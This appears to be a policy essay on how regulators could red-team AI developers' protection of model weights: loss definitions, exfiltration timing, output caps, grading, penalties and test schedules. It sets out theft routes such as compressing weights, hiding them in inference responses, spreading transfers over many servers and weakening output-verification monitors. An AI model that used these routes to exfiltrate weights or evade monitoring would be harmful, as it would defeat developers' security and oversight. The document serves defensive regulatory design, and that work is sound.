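A regulator could say that a developer has lost when a full copy of the weights leaves its network, when a usable part leaves, when the decryption keys leave, or when the red team has kept undetected access for a long time (30 days, say). These definitions give different answers in hard cases:

| What happens in the test | Full copy | Usable part | Keys | Lasting access |
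|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders stop an unencrypted transfer on the second day, after 90 per cent of the file has gone | No loss | Probably a loss | No loss | No loss |
| A heavily compressed copy leaves within hours | No loss, read literally | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| The encrypted file leaves, but the key does not | Loss, read literally | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| The key leaves, but the file does not | No loss | No loss | Loss | No loss |
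| The red team controls a machine that can read the weights for three months and takes nothing | No loss | No loss | No loss | Loss |

The developer in the first row could argue that it stopped the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts an attack as failed, when calculating a thief's chances, if the defender notices before the thief has taken the whole model. The paper assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

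Their own experiments cast doubt on using that standard in a test. They compressed a small model to about a sixteenth of its size and retrained it briefly, and it then scored almost as well as the original on a test of general knowledge. If a leading model compresses as well, a thief who has taken 90 per cent of the file has moved over 14 times as much data as a usable copy requires.

The experiments don't fully settle the question, because the researchers compressed whole models rather than removing a tenth of one. A second, larger model also lost more of its ability, though they retrained it on much less data. They think compression of up to 100 times may be possible, but that estimate relies partly on a still larger model that they did not fully evaluate. A cautious regulator could set the threshold at 5 per cent of the file's size, slightly less than a sixteenth. If the dummy is an openly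 available model, specialists can also try to rebuild it from whatever the red team got out, which would show whether the threshold is sensible.

Losing only a key or only an encrypted file is a partial loss. Thiergart and colleagues propose that AI chips keep their keys in a protected store that the rest of the machine cannot read, so a red team that obtained a key would have found a serious flaw even without the file. An encrypted file is useless to a thief without its key, but the developer can't re-encrypt a stolen copy. The regulator should therefore add up losses across tests, because a red team that takes the file one year and its key the next has the model.

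Lasting access matters because it lets a thief choose when to start copying. The limit of thirty days is arbitrary, however, and a better one would depend on how long a theft takes.

### Detection, response and the size of the file

The time a thief needs to get a file out is the file's size divided by the rate at which data leaves. The developer can stop the theft only if it detects and responds to it in less time than that.

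Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, copying them out takes about 56 hours. If the staff notice after 20 hours and need another six to cut the connection, the thief gets 47 per cent of the file. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying the whole file takes about 231 days. If the developer fails the test once 5 per cent of the file has been taken, it has less than three hours to stop the theft at the faster rate and less than 12 days at the slower one.

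Compression shortens these times a great deal:

| Outgoing rate | Whole file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 56 hours | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 14 days | 2.3 days |

The calculation also fails if the thief uses several channels at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each could send 100 kilobytes a second, together they would send out the whole 2-terabyte file in 33 minutes, before any human could react. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total data leaving the building as well as a limit on each machine.

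A person can avoid network limits by copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, and copying them at 500 megabytes a second would take just over an hour. The relevant response is a guard searching bags at the door, which a test of the network alone would not cover.

The developer also can't block all outgoing data, since customers expect answers. A thief who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose recording every answer, regenerating a random sample of them on a trusted machine, and looking for differences that normal variation can't explain. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. But they treat the weights as incompressible, and compressing them 16-fold would cut 200 days to less than two weeks.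 They also assume that the thief has no other way to get the weights out and can't tamper with the records or the trusted machine.

They worry less about slow theft, because a model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. This is reasonable if the thief wants to compete with the developer. It is less reassuring if the model can help someone make a weapon, since it can still do that after a better model comes out.

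Detection also depends partly on luck. Brown and colleagues assume the thief has the same chance of being caught each day. If that chance is 1 per cent, a thief sending 100 kilobytes a second, who needs 231 days to copy the whole file, has about a 10 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed (0.99²³¹). If the file is compressed to a sixteenth of its size, the chance rises to 86 per cent. A developer that catches the red team on day nine of a single test may have a reliable alarm or may have been lucky.

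### A cap on outgoing data

The draft SL5 standard is meant to make the defenders' speed matter less. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave around the weights, so that theft would take too long "even if attempts go undetected". *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

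The draft acknowledges that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. It leaves the limits to be set according to the threat and the model's size. Under RAND's suggested limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, an attacker could extract a copy compressed to a sixteenth of its original size in 15 months, and one compressed to a hundredth in 73 days. Developers should therefore base the cap on the smallest useful copy.

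The draft also lets larger transfers leave the enclave on encrypted disks, which the cap does not cover. A red team should try to add a disk to an approved shipment or get a disk's decryption key. It should also check whether the hardware enforces the cap, and whether several enclaves hold the same model, because a thief could take a different part from each.

With the cap in place, a developer might pass merely because the test ended. In four months at 100 kilobytes a second, a red team could remove only about half of a 2-terabyte file. The regulator can solve this by counting access as a loss once it has lasted longer than a theft would take. If thieves could remove a compressed copy in 14 days, a red team that has spent 15 days unnoticed on a machine that can read the weights and send data out has done enough, and can stop and tell the control team.

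### How little a few passes prove

The NRC judged two of its 33 exercises in 2025 ineffective, or 6 per cent. With so few failures, any true rate from about 1 to 20 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval) could plausibly have produced this result. Eight years of exercises, with eight failures in roughly 264, narrow the range to between about 1 and 6 per cent.

A regulator of AI developers would have far less data. Suppose it tests five developers once each and all five pass. Even if developers failed 45 per cent of such tests on average, all five would pass about one time in 20 (0.55⁵). To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, the regulator would need 29 passes and no failures, which would take almost ten years for a team that can test three developers a year.

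Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat every test as independent. The NRC usually ran two exercises at each plant during an inspection, so one badly trained guard force could account for both of a year's failures. AI developers may rent computers from the same cloud provider and be tested by the same red team. If one login check at that provider stopped the red team every time, the five passes would be little better evidence than one. A thief who found a way past that check could steal the weights of all five developers.

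NRC inspectors also design scenarios around suspected weak points rather than choosing them at random, so 6 per cent is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. Real thieves look for weak points too, but they may know about different ones.

A test is more informative when the developer fails it than when the developer passes, because a successful theft proves that a route exists, while a failed attempt rules out only what the red team tried. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can show by observation that a computer system is insecure, but not that it is secure.

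For example, suppose half of all developers have weak defences, and a red team beats weak defences 40 per cent of the time and strong ones 2 per cent of the time. If a developer loses, the chance that its defences are weak rises from 50 to 95 per cent, whereas if it passes, the chance falls only to 38 per cent. The 95 per cent figure assumes that the red team won by a realistic route. If the control team gave it access that no thief could get, the loss is much weaker evidence of weak defences.

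### A verdict, a grade or a lesson

A pass-or-fail grade is easy to write into a law and hard for a company to explain away. But it gives the same grade to a developer that caught the red team after ten minutes and one that never noticed the red team and kept its weights only because a cable was faulty. It also gives the developer a strong reason to dispute the scenario. King argued that the NRC's labels had the same effect.

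At the other extreme, European bank tests have no pass mark. The ECB is strict mainly about how the bank conducts the test. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), if a bank breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, the ECB can stop the test and order another. It can also refuse to certify the test, although the bank may then continue the test for its own benefit.

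A regulator of AI developers should copy this strictness, because a developer that tips off its defenders ruins the evidence. Leaving out a verdict is harder to justify for AI developers than for banks. Banks already have supervisors with many other powers over them, while AI developers have no comparable supervisor. A bank can also often repay stolen money, but nobody can return stolen weights.

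A graded result would keep most of the detail and still give the law a clear line to use:

| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
| Held | Defenders found and removed the red team before it could read the weights or take a key |
| Held unnoticed | The red team never reached the weights or a key, but nobody noticed it |
| Partial loss | The red team took a key or an encrypted file, or could read the weights but was stopped below the threshold |
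| Loss | More than 5 per cent of readable weights left, the red team had both file and key, or it kept access for longer than a theft would take |
| No result | A fault in the test decided the outcome |

By this scale, the developer that stopped the transfer at 90 per cent has lost, but the report would also record that the developer noticed on the second day. Every grade should come with its conditions, such as "held for five weeks against outsiders with no help". Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit findings to state their assumptions.

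People will still argue about grades, especially about what counts as noticing the theft. If an alarm sounds and an analyst closes it without investigating, the defenders should get no credit, because the thief would have carried on.

### After a loss

Mitch and colleagues found that most security regulators in other industries use penalties sparingly, and mainly to get problems fixed. The consequences for an AI developer could follow the same principle and become more severe only if the weakness remains. In the invented OC4 test, for example, the red team took the dummy weights out unnoticed 11 days after receiving a researcher's account. Under this approach, the developer would face more severe consequences only if it failed to fix the weakness that the test exposed.

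The developer should first put compensatory measures in place within a day or two, because the red team has shown that its route works and a real thief may already know about it. The developer could stop researchers' accounts from reading whole weight files, require a second person to approve each transfer, and cut the rate at which data can leave its network. Cutting that rate to a tenth gives the defenders ten times as long to react. Hasty measures can hinder research or slow the service to customers, and temporary ones can become permanent unnoticed, so the regulator should give each measure an end date. It should also check that each measure blocks the red team's route.

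Without a deadline, the proper repair may never happen, as the Pentagon's experience shows. SAFE-AI's 30-day deadline for critical problems would be long enough to change permissions or remove a forgotten backup, but far too short to fix a weakness in the chips. Thiergart and colleagues expect new hardware protections to take years. A single deadline would push developers towards whatever they can finish in time. It would be better to set a separate deadline for each repair, keep the compensatory measures until then, and review progress every month, as Mitch and colleagues suggest.

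The regulator should also resist adding a new general requirement after every loss. Herley argues that nobody can prove a safeguard unnecessary, so lists of safeguards tend to grow. The regulator could avoid some of this growth by ordering the developer to close the route the attackers used and letting it choose the method.

A retest is the only direct evidence that the repair works. But if the red team had an even chance of beating the original defences, the developer would pass a single retest half the time without repairing anything. Requiring it to withstand three independent attempts would cut that to about one in eight. A developer might also block the exact path the red team took and leave a similar one open. The retest should therefore start from the same researcher's account and let the red team look for a new path as well. The main objection is that each retest occupies testers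 who could be examining another developer. Starting from the account saves the team from breaking in again, which might cut the time needed from four months to two or three weeks.

Limits on training or deployment are the most powerful consequence of failing a test and the hardest to justify after only one. They would put pressure on a developer rich enough to ignore fines, and would stop it from training a more valuable model behind defences that have already failed. But they would do little to protect the weights it already has. Suspending a public service would stop weights from leaving through responses to customers, but would not stop a disloyal researcher from copying them to a disk. A long halt could also cost the developer billions of dollars because one red team got lucky, and could help competitors whose security is worse but untested.

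Developers have accepted the principle before. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause training or delay deployment if its safeguards fell short. The May 2025 version required the company to be "highly protected" against non-state thieves before deploying certain models, but Anthropic itself judged whether it met that standard. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A regulator's limit would be harder to drop. It would also apply to competitors, which would remove one of the main reasons for a company to abandon it.

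The regulator should use such limits only if the developer misses a deadline without good reason or loses the retest, and it should keep them narrow. The developer could keep serving its existing models, with the compensatory measures in place, but could not put the weights of a more capable model in the data centre that failed until it won a retest. It could still train that model somewhere with better defences.

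## How often to test infrastructure that keeps changing

A developer that wins a retest has shown only that its defences worked on the systems it had that month. AI developers keep rewriting their software, hiring researchers and moving weights into new data centres, so the network that was tested may no longer exist two years later. A nuclear plant's fences and cooling pumps change slowly, so the results of a two-year-old exercise still apply to roughly the same site.

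### How quickly a result goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks", because AI systems and the software around them change constantly. Developers do not publish how often they change the defences around their weights, but the dates of new models give a rough idea. Britain's AI Security Institute dates Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to November 2025, Opus 4.6 to February 2026 and Mythos Preview to April. At that pace, about 14 more models would come out between tests three years apart. The developer has to store each one, copy it to the machines that run it and decide who may read it. It may guard them all in the same way, so its defences may change less often than its models.

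The pace of change may also be rising. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by Mowshowitz (2026), gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate covers models, not servers or staff, but a company that builds models faster probably changes the systems around them faster too.

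The risk from small changes adds up. Suppose that each week brings a 2 per cent chance that some change opens a new route to the weights. The chance that a pass was still valid would be 78 per cent after 12 weeks (0.98¹²), 35 per cent after a year and 4 per cent after three years. If a nuclear plant faced the same 2 per cent risk each quarter, its pass would still have a 78 per cent chance of being valid after three years.

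Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they assume no longer hold. Testers might find that the defences held while the weights were in one data centre and 40 people could read them. That finding would lapse when the developer moved a copy to a second data centre. The conditions should cover only where the copies are, who can read them and how data can leave, because no finding would last a week if every software update cancelled it. Findings about hardware or door guards may stay true for much longer than findings about passwords.

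### The attacker changes too

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, but if it does, that length will double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. If an official attacker description allowed the red team to use agents that could finish one-hour tasks, an equivalent description three years later would allow agents that could finish tasks of 1,024 hours, or about half a working year.

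Task length doesn't measure attack skill, so a model that can complete tasks ten times as long is not ten times as likely to steal a file. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified. A thief has to explore a network that nobody has described while defenders are looking for them, and a single mistake can set off an alarm.

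Two other measures use hacking tasks, which are closer to what a thief does. One comes from AISI and the other from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, whose results The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, mostly software tasks | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 1,024 times |
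| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | About 200 times |
| Lyptus, hacking tasks | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | About 80 times |
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 1.7 times | About 23 times |

The METR trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If doubling took 10 per cent longer, there would still be nine doublings in three years. AISI's estimate has been less stable. A regulator using its November figure would have expected 23-fold growth over three years, but would have had to raise that to 200-fold three months later. AISI adds that the newest models have since clearly exceeded even the faster trend.

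All four rows show that a fixed description of the attacker goes out of date well within three years. By 2029, a list of permitted tools from 2026 might describe an attacker weaker than an ordinary criminal. Letting the red team use the best public model on the day of the test keeps each new test current, but it doesn't update old results. Defenders will have better agents too, so a developer's chances against an attacker could get worse, stay the same or even improve, and only a new test would show which.

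A test with the strongest commercial model gives some margin, because thieves may prefer downloadable models, which are weaker but can be run without their makers' safeguards or logs. But the margin is small and shrinking. AISI found that the best downloadable model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for earlier ones. The cyber security agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similarly warned that month that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

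### Periodic, triggered and continuous tests

A regulator can test at fixed intervals, after particular events, or continuously. The costs below assume $25,000 per tester per month, based on the hypothetical 20-person red team that spends $2 million in four months.

| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic: 20 testers for four months every two years | Deep weaknesses, forgotten copies, staff who fail to notice an intruder | Weaknesses that appear between tests | $1 million a year |
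| Triggered: six testers for three weeks | Mistakes in a large change | A slow build-up of small changes | About $100,000 per test |
| Continuous: six testers all year | Short-lived weaknesses, poor detection of a patient intruder | Routes the team has stopped trying, and often buildings and people | $1.8 million a year |

The NRC and the EU's bank rules both set a three-year interval between periodic tests. The ECB may change the interval for the banks it supervises. A voluntary test does not delay the next required one, so a bank cannot put off the official test by ordering an easy one, but it also has one less reason to do extra testing. *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (Few-Wiegratz 2026), written for a vendor, estimates that a bank's first test takes about six months from preparation to certificate and often costs over £200,000 in outside fees. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer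 could release two new models in that time.

The NRC's staff have recently moved towards inspecting computer security less often. King proposed inspecting it at nuclear plants every three years instead of every two, because compliance had improved since early inspections found many problems. King acknowledged that, as plants install more digital equipment, inspectors might find some weaknesses later than they would on the two-year schedule. That delay may be acceptable at a plant that replaces its computers slowly, but it is a poor precedent for an AI developer.

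European rules already combine tests triggered by events with tests at fixed intervals. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, lists tests after larger changes, incidents or upgrades, tests of critical systems at least once a year, and the full mock attack every three years. For an AI developer, sensible triggers would be a new class of model, a new data centre, and a serious break-in at the developer or one of its suppliers. A new data centre should be tested before the weights arrive, so that a mistake during the test cannot expose them.

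A sudden improvement in attackers' tools should also trigger a new test. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw for the models to find.

The weak point of tests triggered by changes is deciding whether a trigger has occurred. A developer that wants to avoid a test could describe a new data centre as an extension of an old one, or release a new class of model in two smaller steps. The regulator should therefore define the triggers in advance and require notice before weights move to a new site. Even honest reporting would miss gradual change. For example, no single event would have triggered a test of the federal agency that kept a former employee's password file for years.

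**Continuous tests.** In the Pentagon's persistent cyber operations, red teams keep long-term access to military networks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Defense Department quickly set up a remote-work system. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, a persistent team found configuration faults that would have let an enemy into the unclassified networks of military commands, and the department issued instructions for fixing them. A triggered test could also have found the faults, but someone would have had to arrange it during a lockdown, when many planned assessments were on hold. The persistent team was already in place and could work remotely.

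The main limit on frequent testing is the supply of expert testers. In 2020 DOT&E had persistent teams at six commands, and a shortage of experts was already limiting their growth. Automated tools could help. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need their own attacking agents, because agents make it easy to attack many systems at once, including obscure ones that were not worth a human hacker's time. An agent could check every night whether any ordinary employee's account can read the weights, which six human testers could not do across a large company.

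### Objections to constant attack

Defenders who face the same attackers every week learn to recognise them, as those in CISA's five-month test had done with their own red teams. A developer can reduce this problem by changing its tools and testers often, but cannot remove it, because the same managers will still choose both. An outside team that the defenders have never met is the best check.

Frequent tests may also teach staff to ignore alarms. If nine out of ten intrusions turn out to be tests, a busy analyst will be tempted to assume the tenth is one too. The developer can require a full response to every alarm until someone outside the security team confirms its source, but this takes a lot of staff time. DOT&E does report that military commands that regularly train under cyberattack sustain their missions better, with fewer losses. But DOT&E runs the programme, and the commands that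 train most may have been better to begin with.

Automated tools could also draw attention away from buildings and people. An agent can scan 10,000 servers overnight, but it cannot test whether a guard would stop someone carrying out a drive. Managers might then feel reassured by a rising count of blocked network attacks even if their guards never search bags. The developer needs a separate budget for physical tests and for tests of whether staff can be deceived, and someone other than the network team should control it.

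The most serious problem is that the testers' access is worth stealing. A thief who took over a standing red team's accounts would have working routes into the network, and the defenders might mistake the theft for a test. Passwords that expire after each run, agents that can reach only dummy weights, and a separate store for the findings would reduce the danger but not eliminate it. If a regulator ran the constant attacks, one break-in at the regulator could expose every developer at once, which is a good reason to leave these attacks to the developers.

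### A combined schedule

Brundage and colleagues recommend combining all three kinds of review for audits, and the same approach would suit mock attacks. The intervals here are a judgement, not a calculation:

| Part | When | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker description | Revised every six months, or sooner after a jump in AI hacking ability | Regulator |
| Full test | On a date the defenders do not know, at least every two years | Regulator, with attackers it chooses and pays |
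| Short test | Before weights enter a new data centre, and after a new class of model or a serious incident | Regulator decides when and what to attack; a private firm can do the rest |
| Daily attacks | All the time | Developer, following the regulator's minimum list |

The Pentagon has revised its attacker description this often before. DOT&E's report for 2004 notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had committed to updating its assessment of attackers' capabilities every six months. Revising a description also costs far less than running a test.

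The regulator must run the full test itself, so that the developer cannot steer the attack away from its own weakest point. The regulator must also decide when a trigger has occurred, since the developer benefits from denying it.

A team of 20 could just about keep to this schedule. Testing five developers every two years would occupy the team for ten months of each year and leave 40 tester-months. If planning and training took half of those, the rest would cover about five short tests a year, or one per developer. The regulator could not test every new model, so the developers' daily attacks would have to cover ordinary releases.

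A developer that attacks its own systems can make the attacks too weak, whether deliberately or not. The regulator should be able to read the raw results, not just a summary. It could also have a trusted employee create a harmless vulnerability, such as an account that can read the dummy weights but shouldn't, and see how long the daily attacks take to find it. If they miss it for a month, the developer's clean results for that month are weak evidence that its systems were secure.

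Developers might accept frequent testing more readily if it came with help making repairs. According to DOT&E, US Pacific Command and several other commands asked in 2014 for more frequent assessments, which included advice on repairs. The nuclear industry, by contrast, asked for fewer NRC-led exercises. The comparison is imperfect because the commands did not face the same commercial pressures as a plant owner, but a regulator could offer developers a few days of the red team's time after each test to help with repairs.
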